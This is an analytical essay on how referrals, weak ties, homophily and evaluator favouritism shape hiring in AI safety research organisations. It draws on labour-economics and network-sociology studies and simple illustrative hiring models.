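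The referred workers performed better and stuck with the work longer, and their visible characteristics didn't fully explain the difference. They may have been trying not to embarrass their friends. To test this, Pallais and Sands ran an experiment in which people answered questions about an airline's website every other day for 12 days. According to the AEA RCT Registry, one version was designed to minimize the referrer's influence. The researchers found no evidence that referred workers put in more effort for the referrer's sake. The referrals seem to have carried information about the workers.

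Referred workers did especially well when they worked directly with their referrers. Some of what a manager sees in a former collaborator may therefore depend on the two of them working together, and a reference that describes that work accurately could still overstate how well the candidate will do in another team.

### Whom people choose to refer

Referrers have their own motives. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral*, recruited 561 men door to door in Kolkata, paid them to solve logic puzzles, and offered them money to come back with a male friend or relative who would be good at the same task. They randomly promised some of the men a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 that depended on how well the person they brought did. These sums were not trivial, since the median daily income in the area was 110 rupees.

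With the larger bonus, men became about 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative and 8 points more likely to bring a co-worker. These are large shifts, because under the fixed fees only about one in seven brought a relative and one in eight a co-worker. Some men on fixed fees had evidently used the referral to do their family a favour.

The bonus didn't improve the recruits' average performance. But when referrers were good at the puzzles themselves, the larger bonus brought in clearly better people, and details on a CV didn't account for the improvement. The weaker puzzle-solvers also switched from relatives to co-workers, but their choices were no better. While the recruits worked, Beaman and Magruder asked the referrers how many of the four puzzles their man would solve. The predictions were informative if the referrer was good at the puzzles and close to worthless otherwise.

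A simple model in the paper shows why a poor judge of ability is hard to motivate. Suppose a man would gain 20 rupees' worth of family goodwill by bringing his cousin instead of the friend who seems most able. If he can tell able people from less able ones 75% of the time, the bonus has to exceed 40 rupees before he'll choose the friend. If he is right only 60% of the time, it has to exceed 100 rupees, because he is less confident that the friend will earn it for him.

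A good reference requires someone who can recognise ability and has a reason to report it truthfully. Senior AI safety researchers can presumably recognise ability in the kind of work they do themselves. On truthfulness, Beaman and Magruder point out that in ordinary workplaces an employee's reputation suffers after a bad referral. That penalty should be heavier in a field small enough for referees and employers to deal with each other repeatedly, but the temptation to help a friend is probably stronger there too.

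Paying for referrals can lower their quality if the payment doesn't depend on it. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programmes at random in a grocery chain, with bonuses of different sizes. Larger bonuses brought in somewhat more referrals, but of lower quality.

The programmes still cut staff turnover by 15%. Most of the reduction came from staff who had not been referred, who stayed longer in shops with a programme than in shops without one. The best-supported explanation is that staff valued having a say in hiring. An organisation that credits its low turnover to the quality of its referred recruits could therefore be wrong.

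### Information and favouritism in research

Research is harder to judge than puzzles or supermarket work, which have fairly clear standards of performance. This difficulty makes inside knowledge more valuable and favouritism easier to hide.

Spain's centralised promotion exams for academics provided an unusually good test of how connections affect promotion, because they assigned evaluators to committees at random. Chance therefore determined which of two equally well-connected candidates had an acquaintance on the committee. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, found that an acquaintance on the committee made promotion significantly more likely. Having a co-author or PhD adviser there increased the chance of promotion as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. A weaker link, such as someone who had sat on the candidate's thesis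 committee, had about a quarter of that effect.

They then compared the research records of the promoted candidates. Those with a weak link on the committee went on to be more productive than other successful candidates, so their acquaintances seem to have known something useful. Those with a strong link, such as an adviser, colleague or co-author, had worse records both before and after promotion, so favouritism outweighed whatever extra these evaluators knew.

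This is a concern for AI safety because Teichman's managers put most trust in people who had worked closely with the candidate. The parallel isn't exact, since a manager who hires a former collaborator bears the consequences of a bad choice, while an evaluator on a national committee loses much less. A mentor who recommends a student to *another* organisation is closer to the Spanish evaluator, so employers have most reason to discount that kind of recommendation.

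Waiting years to see how candidates turn out isn't always practical, but Bramoullé and Huremović (2017) propose a test that uses only data from the time of the decision. Evaluators with private information about connected candidates will sometimes reject one whose CV looks strong or promote one whose CV looks weak, so their decisions about these candidates should look more random to an outsider who has only the CVs. Pure favouritism would make connected candidates more successful without making the decisions any harder to predict from their CVs. A fellowship with a few years of applications on file could run the same test.

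Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied a similar problem in grant review at the US National Institutes of Health, where reviewers may know a great deal about proposals in their own area but also want that area to get the money. Li measured closeness by whether reviewers had cited an applicant's earlier work, then compared applicants who were cited by the same number of reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent rather than temporary panel members. The paper's online appendix checks that the quality of these applicants was statistically similar.

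Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. Their expertise improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them, so replacing them with impartial strangers could have led to worse decisions. A similar change in AI safety hiring would carry the same risk. An assessor with no ties to the field would have no friends to favour, but might not be able to tell a promising alignment proposal from one that is merely well written.

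Li's calculation covers only people who applied. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Li described a student from a minority group or a rural institution who looks at a "very clubby" field and decides not to enter it. Others may apply but put less work into their research because they expect to lose. Comparing winning and losing applications would not reveal either effect.

### Reliability and original work

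Most of the benefits in these studies concern reliability, such as staying in the job, finishing the task and avoiding truck accidents. Researchers need to be reliable too, and an overstretched supervisor will notice reliability first. But a field also needs some people with good ideas that nobody around them has had.

A colleague can judge someone's reliability within a few months by seeing whether their code runs and their drafts arrive on time. Good original ideas are rare, and it can take years to find out whether an idea was good. Even an honest referee will therefore judge originality much less accurately than reliability, and this alone can tilt hiring toward reliability.

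Suppose an employer values reliability and originality equally, and that each has a variance of 1 among candidates. The reference measures reliability with an error variance of 1 and originality with an error variance of 9. One candidate is 2 standard deviations above average in reliability and average in originality, and another is the reverse. Using only the reference, the employer will on average estimate the reliable candidate's combined score at 1.0 and the original candidate's at 0.2, although their true totals are equal. The numbers are invented, but the same bias arises whenever a reference is more accurate about one quality than the other.

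Bias could add to this. The reviewers Li studied favoured their own areas, and a referee who thinks a student's project rests on a mistaken view of AI risk may sincerely report that the student has poor judgement. The referee will sometimes be right, but the employer can't easily tell when, particularly if it shares the referee's view.

There is also evidence that references can pick out creative people. Burks and colleagues found more patents among referred workers, and the Spanish evaluators' weak acquaintances later did more research than their peers. Patents and publications are imperfect measures of creativity, since a person can produce many by extending familiar ideas. Still, these results would be surprising if referrals selected only for dependability.

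The MATS figures on referees can't settle the matter for AI safety, because they leave out what the referees wrote and rely on mentors' ratings, which are themselves insiders' opinions. A better test would compare the text of old references with the candidates' later work, as judged by people who didn't know the candidates and didn't all share the mentors' approach.

Until someone does this, it makes sense to give references more weight for some jobs than for others. For a junior post in a team with little time to supervise, a colleague's report that someone works well alone is close to what the employer needs to know. The same report is much less useful for choosing who should lead a new research programme, where a stranger's published work may be better evidence than a friend's praise.

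## Which acquaintances pass on news of jobs

A reference can't help people who never hear about a job, because they can't apply for it. In 1973 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are often a more useful source of news about jobs than close friends, even though close friends care more about helping. His reason was that acquaintances hear about things that a person's close friends don't.

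### Why bridges are weak ties

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defines the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people spend together, the intensity of their feelings, how much they confide in each other, and the favours they exchange. Roughly, a *strong tie* is a close friendship and a *weak tie* is an acquaintance.

The argument starts from the idea that a person's close friends tend to know each other. Suppose Ana spends 60% of her time with Ben and 40% with Chloe. Chance alone would put all three together 24% of the time. Ben and Chloe will probably get on, because people tend to resemble their close friends, so both probably resemble Ana and therefore each other. Disliking a close friend's close friend is also uncomfortable.

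Granovetter then exaggerated this tendency into a rule: if Ana is close to both Ben and Chloe, then Ben and Chloe always know each other at least slightly. A *bridge* is a tie that provides the only path between two people, and so between the groups around them. Under the rule, Ana's close friendship with Ben can't be a bridge if she is also close to Chloe, because Chloe knows Ben and news can get from Ana to Ben through her. So a strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other close friends, which is rare. Bridges are therefore almost always weak ties, though plenty of weak ties aren't bridges.

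Even without a direct tie, two people in a large network are nearly always connected by some other path, but it may be very long. If the only other path between two research groups runs through a dozen people, news of a vacancy is unlikely to get through. A weak tie that provides a short path can therefore be almost as useful as a true bridge, which is the only path between two groups.

The rule has exceptions, but the tendency seems real. In one study that Granovetter cites, researchers asked 851 pupils at a Michigan school to list their eight best friends in order. They then picked small groups of pupils at random and followed the lists from friend to friend. They reached the fewest people by following first and second choices, because the closest friends kept naming one another, and the most by following seventh and eighth choices.

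### Granovetter's job-changers

Granovetter tested the idea on people in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. The full study, *Getting a job* (1974, second edition 1995), covered 282 men in professional, technical and managerial work, 56% of whom had found their jobs through personal contacts. Granovetter asked 54 of the men who had used contacts how often they had been seeing the contact at the time. Only 17% said at least twice a week, while 56% said less often than that but more than once a year, and 28% said once a year or less. Many of the contacts were old college friends, former colleagues or former employers. Some men had forgotten the contact existed until they ran into each other again.

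This evidence is rather thin for such a famous theory. The sociologist Duncan Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, thinks the 1973 paper is the most cited ever published in a sociology journal, and points out that it is almost entirely qualitative. The middle category is also broad enough to include people who met every week.

A more serious problem is that most people have far more acquaintances than close friends. Suppose each man had 10 close friends, whom he saw at least twice a week, and 190 acquaintances. If everyone he knew were equally likely to help, close friends would account for 5% of the jobs. They accounted for 17%, and acquaintances for the other 83%, so each close friend would have been nearly four times as likely to help as each acquaintance. Granovetter discussed this objection in a footnote but had no data on how many acquaintances people had.

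### Facebook and LinkedIn

Facebook's records include the friends who didn't help as well as those who did. Gee, Jones and Burke (2017), in *Social networks and labor markets*, used its data on 6 million users. They couldn't see who had told whom about a job, so they looked for cases in which one of two existing friends joined a firm and the other joined it more than a year later. They measured closeness by how often people tagged each other in photos and wrote on each other's pages, and by how many friends they shared (Burke, Jones and Gee, 2016, *How strong and weak ties help you find a job*).

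More than 90% of the friends who appeared to have helped were weak ties. But most friends of any kind were weak ties, and a single strong tie was more likely to help than a single weak one. As in the invented example of the 10 friends and 190 acquaintances, acquaintances help more people in total because there are so many of them. A strong tie was twice as useful in South Africa as in Sweden, according to Tufts Now's *Which Facebook “friends” help most when looking for a job?* (2017).

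Close friends may end up at the same firm without either helping the other, because they have similar skills and want similar things. Burke and colleagues allowed for age, sex and schooling, but acknowledge that similarities they couldn't measure might explain the result.

A randomised experiment can get round this problem, and LinkedIn had already run some for its own purposes. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly assigned users to different versions of the software that recommends new contacts under the heading "People You May Know". Some versions led people to add more close contacts, and others more distant ones. Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) later analysed the results in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*. The experiments involved over 20 million people, who made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Because the assignment was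 random, the researchers could separate the effect of new contacts from the effect of being the sort of person who makes them.

A new contact was most likely to lead to a job when the two people had about ten contacts in common. Additional mutual contacts made a job more likely up to that number and less likely beyond it. In a commentary on the study, Wang and Uzzi (2022) report that a tie with ten mutual contacts was nearly twice as likely to lead to a job as a tie with one. They suggest that a few shared contacts give someone a reason to help, while too many mean that the person has no news to offer. When Rajkumar and colleagues measured closeness by the number of messages instead, the weakest ties were the most likely to lead to a job.

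Rajkumar and colleagues see this as contradicting the Facebook result. When they ignored the random assignment and looked only for correlations, strong ties appeared more useful on LinkedIn too. This suggests hidden similarities explain at least part of the advantage of strong ties on Facebook.

Both findings can be true because they concern different ties. The Facebook friendships already existed, and some had presumably lasted for decades. The LinkedIn experiments changed which new contacts people added on the site's recommendation. Someone with 25 mutual contacts on LinkedIn may be a stranger who works in the same industry. A person's best friend could be more likely to help than any one acquaintance, even if *new* contacts are more useful when they come from slightly outside the person's usual circle.

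The effect also varied by industry. Weak ties led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software, allow remote work or are well suited to machine learning. Strong ties led to more applications in industries that use less software and fewer robots. AI safety research resembles the first group. But this part of the study counted applications, because too little time had passed to see who got the jobs. The result is therefore evidence about where people look for work. Employers in digital industries may be no more willing than others to hire a distant acquaintance.

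### Variety and volume

An acquaintance may know about several jobs and mention only one. Aral and Van Alstyne (2011), in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, argue that people with varied contacts tend to hear less from each one.

Alex has two acquaintances who don't know each other. Each knows of four job openings that the other doesn't, and tells him about two. Beth has two close friends who both know of the same four openings, and each tells her about three. Alex hears of four openings. Beth hears of three from the first friend, and there is a three-in-four chance that the second will mention the one she is missing, so on average she hears of 3.75. Alex hears of slightly more openings than Beth, but small changes to the example would reverse this.

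| Situation | Openings Alex hears of | Openings Beth hears of |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex's contacts each mention one opening, and Beth's each mention four | 2 | 4 |
| Alex has already heard of half the openings his second contact knows | 3 | 3.75 |
| Each contact knows of 12 openings instead of four | 4 | 5.25 |
| All the openings change between Beth's two conversations | 4 | 6 |

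Acquaintances are therefore most useful when they know different things, when there isn't much to know, and when the news changes slowly.

Aral and Van Alstyne tested the theory on ten months of e-mail at an American executive recruiting firm. When a recruiter's network became one standard deviation more varied, the flow of messages per contact fell by 21% on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in that flow went with an increase of 0.35 standard deviations in the total new information received, compared with only 0.07 for the same increase in network variety. Varied networks did more to widen the range of topics. The study covers only one firm, and the researchers had no record of phone calls or face-to-face conversations.

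The theory also makes the industry difference on LinkedIn harder to explain. MIT News' *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment* suggests that a wide range of contacts is more valuable in digital industries because those industries change quickly. Yet in Aral and Van Alstyne's model, fast-changing information is a reason to rely on *close* contacts, who pass it on before it goes out of date. The cause of the difference is still unclear.

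For AI safety, the third row of the table is probably the most important. People who go to the same conferences and read the same forum tend to know about the same vacancies, so a tenth acquaintance inside the field may add little. Employers who rely on word of mouth have the same problem. If ten members of staff tell their friends about a job, and those friends tell theirs, many people will hear about it repeatedly, but a suitable engineer at a bank won't hear about it.

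Close contacts also pass on things that acquaintances keep to themselves, such as what a manager is like to work for. This may matter more to women. Wang and Uzzi cite a study of graduate students in which weak ties alone seemed to be enough only for men. Women competing for the same jobs also seemed to need strong ties to other women, presumably because these friends could tell them how an employer treated women in leadership. Granovetter's job-changers were all men, and the LinkedIn study had no demographic data.

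### Bridges and good ideas

Ideas can also pass through ties between separate groups. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. Its business units had little contact with each other. Among the 89 most senior people in the network, only 15 of 514 working relationships directly linked managers in different units.

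Burt asked the managers for one change that would improve the supply chain, and 455 of them suggested one. Two senior executives then rated the suggestions from 1 to 5 without knowing who had made them. Suggestions from managers whose discussion partners mostly didn't talk to each other had an average rating of 2.4, and 14% were dismissed by both executives. When the partners mostly did talk to each other, the average was 1.5 and 43% were dismissed by both. The difference remained after Burt allowed for rank, age and education.

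Burt calls this "creativity as an import-export business". A manager who knows how two units work can take a routine practice from one and propose it in the other, where it is new. Managers can do this without special genius if they have contacts that their colleagues lack.

People with good ideas may also attract a wider range of contacts, so the study doesn't prove that the contacts produced the ideas. The judges each ran a large business unit and may have been biased toward ideas about connecting units. Burt doubted this but couldn't rule it out.

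The ratings also measure what senior people liked, and Burt accepts that the value of an idea depends on its audience. The first version of Granovetter's own paper, for example, had "alienation" in its title, so a journal editor sent it to experts on alienation, who rejected it (Stanford News, 2023). Granovetter took out the references to alienation, and another journal published it. AI safety researchers who import ideas from other fields may have similar trouble if everyone judging those ideas comes from one tradition.

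Recruitment affects how many bridges a field has. Granovetter points out that people who change jobs link their old workplace to their new one. When a researcher moves from one AI safety group to another, the link is useful to both groups but stays inside the field. A recruit from a hospital or a nuclear regulator brings contacts that nobody else in the office has. Co-authorship records give some idea of how many such links AI safety researchers have.

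### Hearing of a job and being vouched for

Telling someone about a vacancy takes one message, and the sender needn't know whether the person is any good. To vouch for someone, you have to know their work and risk your own reputation. The Facebook and LinkedIn studies can't separate the two, because they count a friend as having helped whenever someone follows that friend to a firm.

Granovetter traced how news of a job had reached 64 of the job-changers he interviewed. In 39% of cases it came straight from the employer, whom the man already knew, and in another 45% it came through one intermediary. Only 16% heard through a longer chain. Those men tended to be younger and at risk of unemployment, and their contacts were much less likely to have put in a word for them. Granovetter says they received "information without influence", much as if they had read about the job in a newspaper.

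So in most of these cases the news came from someone close enough to the employer to help in other ways. Many of Granovetter's weak ties were former colleagues or bosses, who could vouch for a man's work even if they hadn't seen him for a year. A supervisor from five years ago may be better able to give a reference than a close friend in a different profession. Newcomers have no former colleagues in the field, so they can't get help from weak ties of this kind.

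Better advertising helps a little but won't solve that problem. Suppose 100 equally able people hear about a post by word of mouth, and half of them have a trusted reference, which the imaginary employer finds as informative as three interviews. If the employer interviews everyone and picks the person with the highest estimated ability, someone with a reference will get the job about 93% of the time. If the employer also advertises, and 400 equally able people without references apply, people with references will make up only 10% of the applicants, but one of them will still get the job about two-thirds of the time. In practice the employer couldn't interview 500 people, and the strangers would probably do worse.

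A field can therefore advertise jobs widely and still hire from a narrow group. This may be true of AI safety, where some posts attract hundreds of applicants, but the managers John Teichman interviewed put most trust in people they or their colleagues had worked with. If few outsiders apply, an employer should look first at how it spreads news of its jobs. If many apply but hardly any are hired, more advertising will mostly lead to more rejections, and the employer needs another way to judge how good these applicants are.

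## How referrals preserve or change the make-up of a workforce

People tend to know people like themselves, so an organisation that hires its employees' acquaintances will tend to get more of the kind of people it already has. In simple models, hiring this way still changes the organisation's make-up, though more slowly than hiring strangers would, and leads to the same make-up in the end unless something else gives one group an advantage. Referrals tend to magnify such an advantage.

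### Measuring homophily

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed research on homophily going back to the 1920s and found it in marriages, friendships, advice at work, and who appears in public together. In the United States, race and ethnicity divide people's networks most sharply, while sex divides them less than age, religion or education. In one national survey, only 8% of adults who named two or more confidants named anyone of another race.

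Percentages like this are hard to compare because groups differ in size. In figures that McPherson and colleagues cite, about 80% of Jewish marriages were to other Jews, who made up less than 2% of the population. Among the computer scientists in a field where 80% of people had studied that subject, the same figure would be no more than chance. An index named after the sociologist James Coleman separates the two cases:

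(s − w) / (1 − w)

Here, s is the share of a group's ties that are to its own members, and w is the group's share of the population. The top line of the formula is the excess over chance, and the bottom line is the largest excess possible. The score is 0 for a group whose members mix at random and 1 for a group whose members know only each other. The Jewish marriages score (0.80 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02), or about 0.80, and the computer scientists score 0.

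The choice of comparison population can greatly change the score. Suppose that people who came through effective altruism made up 60% of AI safety researchers but only 10% of machine-learning researchers, and that 70% of their professional ties were to each other. They would score 0.25 when compared with AI safety researchers and 0.67 when compared with machine-learning researchers. The lower score describes how people mix once they are in the field, while the higher one also reflects who entered it.

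A high score doesn't show that people prefer their own kind. McPherson and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to schools, workplaces and clubs, which bring similar people together before anyone chooses a friend. A high score isn't inevitable, either. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies of scientific co-authorship find homophily by gender or race and others don't.

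### Similarity in beliefs

Friends also tend to share beliefs, which could result from selection, influence or both. Studies that followed teenagers over time, beginning in the 1970s, found that friends resembled each other in school achievement and marijuana use mainly because they had picked similar friends. McPherson and colleagues think selection almost certainly matters more than influence for political views too, though people may choose friends for their age or education and, as a result, end up with friends who share their politics.

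This is only a weak reason to expect selection to matter in AI safety, because a fellowship mentor spends three months teaching fellows which arguments are sound, and teenagers' friends don't usually do this for each other.

People also overestimate how much their friends agree with them, because they assume agreement and avoid subjects they disagree on. A survey that asked AI safety researchers whether their colleagues shared their views would therefore probably exaggerate the consensus. Asking each researcher for their own views and comparing the answers would be better.

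Departures can also make a group more uniform. McPherson and colleagues describe a study of voluntary associations in which members who were unlike the rest of the group were more likely to leave. An organisation could therefore recruit a varied group every year and still end up with people who are much the same.

### A model of hiring

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An organisation has two types of staff. Type A might be people who entered the field through effective altruism, and type B everyone else. Type A makes up a share x of the staff and a share p of the people the organisation could hire. A share r of hires come through referrals, and a share d of the staff are new each year.

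When employees refer someone, there is a probability h that they pick a person of their own type. Otherwise they pick at random from the pool. (Defined this way, h equals the Coleman index for referrals. A type A employee refers type A people with probability h + (1 − h)p, and using this for s and p for w gives h.) All other hires are random picks from the pool. Type A's share of the staff next year is then:

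(1 − d)x + d[rhx + (1 − rh)p]

The part in square brackets is type A's share of the new hires. Suppose type A starts with 80% of the staff but only 30% of the pool, 70% of hires come through referrals, h is 0.6, and 30% of the staff are new each year. AI safety's growth of about 40% a year would bring in nearly that many new staff even if nobody left. In the first year, type A gets 51% of the new jobs, and its share of the staff falls from 80% to 71%. After five years its share is 49%, compared with 38% if there were no referrals.

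The gap between the staff and the pool shrinks by a fraction d(1 − rh) every year. This is 17.4% with referrals, which halves the gap in 3.6 years, and 30% without them, which halves it in 1.9 years. Referrals alone only delay the change, and type A still eventually falls to 30%, as it does without them, because the type B people who are hired refer others like themselves. The make-up would stay fixed only if every hire came through a referral and everyone always referred their own type.

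Referrals also make the gains from a temporary effort last longer. If an unusual effort one year leaves an organisation's share of type B staff ten percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, 3.8 of those points remain five years later with referrals, compared with 1.7 without.

### Referrals by men and women

The value of 0.6 for h is probably too high for some characteristics. Rubineau and Fernandez (2013), in *Missing Links*, collected figures from three employers on the sex of applicants and their referrers. The table adds the Coleman index for each sex, using applicants without a referral as the population.

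| Employer | Women among applicants without a referral | Women among women's referrals | Women among men's referrals | Index for women | Index for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 65% | 75% | 56% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Factory | 57% | 68% | 44% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| High-tech firm | 37% | 49% | 26% | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Men at the call centre referred mostly women, because most of the people who wanted the job were women. They still referred more men than open recruitment brought in.

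The six index values average about 0.23. If h had that value, type A would make up 42% of the staff after five years, only four points more than without referrals. But sex is one of the weaker divisions in people's networks, so referrals could preserve other characteristics for longer. Nobody seems to have measured h for threat models.

Rubineau and Fernandez then simulated a job in which 65% of the applicants without a referral were women and half of all applicants came through referrals. Over ten years, referrals had the same effect on the workforce as an employer who was about 12% more likely to hire a woman than a man. In the long run, such a bias would raise women's share of the job only from 65% to about 67.5%.

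More than a third of this effect came from what referrers did, and the rest came from men and women knowing different people. Women at the call centre were 20% more likely than men to refer someone, and employees who had been referred were about four times as likely as others to make a referral. Referred employees were less likely to leave while their referrer stayed, but became almost twice as likely to leave after the referrer left. The group that refers most therefore gains extra recruits and keeps them longer. In the simulation, most of the effect disappeared when the under-represented sex referred more often and these ties between referrers and recruits were stronger.

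### How referrals magnify other advantages

Rubineau and Fernandez (2015), in *Tipping points*, calculated what would happen if an organisation hired only through referrals. Let m be the share of men among the people men refer, and w the share of women among the people women refer. The make-up stops changing when men bring in as many women as women bring in men. Women's share at that point is:

(1 − m) / (2 − m − w)

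If men and women refer their own sex equally often, the workforce will eventually be half men and half women, whatever its make-up at the start. Suppose a workforce is 90% male and each sex refers its own 95% of the time. Men will refer a few women, who will go on to refer mostly women. The workforce will still be 74% male after the organisation has replaced its entire staff five times.

Referrals can help a small group grow quickly. Rubineau and Fernandez cite a hiring manager who recalled that after an accounting department hired one Asian employee, its staff soon seemed to be all Asian. They also report that hospitals in the Pacific Northwest that relied more on network recruitment had less gender segregation among their nurses.

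So referrals alone can't explain why some jobs stay male and others stay female. If both sexes referred in the same way everywhere, all jobs would drift toward the same mix. Something else has to favour one group, and referrals then add to that advantage. The hiring model gives an idea of how much they add. The table shows where type A's share settles, with the same values as before except for the change listed in each row.

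| Difference between the types | Type A's final share without referrals | Type A's final share with referrals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Type A staff refer twice as often | 30% | 42% |
| Type B staff leave one and a half times as fast | 39% | 47% |
| Interviewers are twice as likely to pick a type A candidate | 46% | 60% |
| A tenth of type B staff adopt type A's views each year | 49% | 57% |

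(The row on departures assumes that the organisation isn't growing, and the row on interviewers assumes that 70% of candidates have a referral.)

In the last row, the types differ in their beliefs, which can change after someone is hired. Without referrals, almost half the staff end up holding a view that only 30% of the pool holds. An employer who saw this might blame hiring, although the new staff were a fair sample of the pool and some of them changed their minds later.

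At the workplaces in *Tipping points*, these forces nearly cancelled out. Women made up 70.1% of the call centre's staff, and the calculated end point was 70.6%. The factory would move from 63.2% to 59.2% women, and a large multinational from 47.6% to 49.8%. Rubineau and Fernandez also calculated that men at the call centre would have had to refer about 2.4 times as often as women for referrals to stop adding to its imbalance, but women actually referred more.

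Seniority may matter too. Fernandez and Rubineau (2021), in *Network recruitment and the glass ceiling*, studied two firms and found that referrals were worse for women at higher job levels, where an old boys' network would be most likely to operate. But they also found that referrals reduced segregation.

### When a temporary gap becomes permanent

In the hiring model, type B people are always available when the organisation looks for them. In reality, people who expect to be passed over may not prepare for the job.

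*The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson, 2020) models two equally able groups, blues and greens. The blues start with more than their share of the jobs. Each retiring worker refers one newcomer, usually from the same group. The employer can see how good the newcomer is and makes an offer if they seem better than the average person in the open pool. Otherwise, it can hire one person from the pool at random.

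A referral gives a newcomer an extra chance of a job, and blues get more referrals than greens. Greens without referrals also share the pool with people whom other employers have already rejected, so employers expect less of everyone in it. Outsiders suffer in a similar way in Montgomery's model, but the cause there is that able workers know other able workers. In this model the groups are equally able, and the harm comes from which workers employers get to see.

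Employers also lose out. When three blues refer the same talented friend, only one employer can hire that person, and the other two referrals are wasted. If those two had gone to greens, employers would have learned about two more people.

If the two groups are equally inclined to refer their own members, and employers find it worthwhile to hire from the pool, the starting advantage eventually disappears, as in the simpler models. Bolte and colleagues point out that this could take many generations. If blues favour their own more than greens do, blues keep an advantage permanently.

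The result changes when newcomers have to pay for training before they know whether anyone will refer them. In one example, the groups are the same size and training works 90% of the time. The gap between the groups still closes if training costs 1% of what a good worker produces, but it becomes permanent if training costs 7.5%. The greens see that training is less likely to pay off for them, so they don't train, and employers then have good reason not to hire them.

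A newcomer to AI safety may spend months on courses and unpaid projects before getting a job offer, and an engineer with no contacts in the field has less reason to take that risk than a student whose friends already work there. The student Li described, who looks at a clubby field and decides against it, makes the same calculation. Nobody seems to have measured how many people AI safety loses this way.

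In the same model without training costs, a small one-off increase in the number of greens with jobs raises both their employment and total output in every later period, because the extra greens refer others. But employers who pass over good blues to achieve the increase lose some output at first. Larger increases can cause setbacks in some later periods, although the gap eventually closes.

### Whom men choose to refer

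A man who refers only men may know no suitable women, or he may know some but not refer them. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder (2016), in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, distinguished between these explanations with an experiment in Malawi, where a local firm was recruiting people to carry out surveys. The experiment took place in Blantyre and Lilongwe in 2011 and involved 767 applicants, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Job Networks on Women's Recruitment in Malawi*.

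Beaman and colleagues asked male and female applicants to refer someone else, and varied whom they could refer and how much they would earn for it. Men with a free choice referred few women. But when the researchers asked men specifically for a woman, the men were able to refer qualified ones. They evidently knew suitable women and hadn't put them forward.

Paying men more if the person they referred did well didn't change this. In Kolkata, Beaman and Magruder had found that a similar bonus led men to refer fewer relatives and more co-workers, so money can influence some choices about whom to refer but not others. In an earlier version of the Malawi study, Beaman and colleagues attributed the bias to social incentives, such as what a man gains from doing a friend a favour. They also reported that women referred fewer people who qualified for the job, so more referrals by women would not have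 fully solved the problem.

The experiment covered one firm and one kind of job, and researchers asking for a referral may not get the same names as an employer would. Still, it shows that the people someone refers can be unrepresentative of the people they know. An AI safety researcher asked to recommend "someone good" may think first of people from the same fellowship, even after five years of working alongside lawyers or security engineers.

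### Hiring for cultural similarity

Interviewers can favour people like themselves even without referrals. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed one firm's hiring committee. The people hiring wanted competent candidates who also resembled them in hobbies, experiences and manner, and that resemblance often counted for more than how well a candidate would do the job.

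Some of this preference may be sensible in jobs where colleagues work long hours together. But Rivera's evidence comes from a few prestigious industries that attract far more capable applicants than they can hire. Employers in that position can favour similar people and lose little by it. AI safety organisations with hundreds of applicants for a post may be able to do the same.

An employer has a better reason to ask what a candidate thinks about AI risk than to ask about skiing, since someone who thinks the subject is nonsense may not work hard on it. But interviewers screening for mission alignment can easily mistake familiarity with the community for agreement, as some recruiters of generalists in AI safety have done.

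In the hiring model, interviewers who are twice as likely to pick type A candidates raise type A's final share from 30% to 46% without referrals, and to 60% with them. An organisation that banned referrals but kept the same interviewers would therefore prevent only part of the increase. The comparison assumes that the interviewers' preference is pure bias. If type A people were better at the job, the employer would have to weigh that against the loss of variety.

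### Where the pool comes from

So far, we have assumed that the pool is 30% type A whatever the organisation does. But people who apply to AI safety organisations have often come through student groups, retreats and courses run by people already in the field. If the organisers attract people like themselves, the pool will resemble the staff, and hiring from it won't change the make-up of the workforce much.

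Academic hiring works partly this way, because professors train the people who later apply for faculty jobs. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that the most prestigious 20% of American universities train about 80% of the tenured and tenure-track faculty at PhD-granting universities. A department could advertise every post and still find that most applicants were trained by the same few departments.

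Suppose that a share q of the pool came through the field's own network and has the same mix of types as the current staff, while the rest came from outside, where 30% are type A. The gap between the staff and the outside world then shrinks each year by a fraction d(1 − rh)(1 − q). If q is 1, the gap doesn't shrink, and the staff would stay 80% type A even if the organisation grew tenfold, abolished referrals and hired from the pool at random. In that case, any small advantage for type A, such as a slight preference among interviewers, would eventually make the whole staff type A, because no one would be coming in from outside to lower its share.

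The table shows type A's share after five years at different rates of hiring, starting from 80%. In the "networked" pool, q is 0.8. If an organisation doubles in size each year and loses nobody, 50% of its staff at the end of each year are new.

| New staff each year | Open pool, no referrals | Open pool, referrals | Networked pool, no referrals | Networked pool, referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
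| 10% | 60% | 67% | 75% | 77% |
| 30% | 38% | 49% | 67% | 72% |
| 50% | 32% | 39% | 60% | 67% |

With an open pool, fast growth changes an organisation quickly, even one that relies heavily on referrals. At 50% new staff a year, type A's share falls from 80% to 39% in five years. With a networked pool and referrals, the same rate of growth reduces it only to 67%, about the same as with an open pool and 10% new staff a year. AI safety is growing fast enough for its make-up to change within a few years, but growth alone doesn't show that it will.

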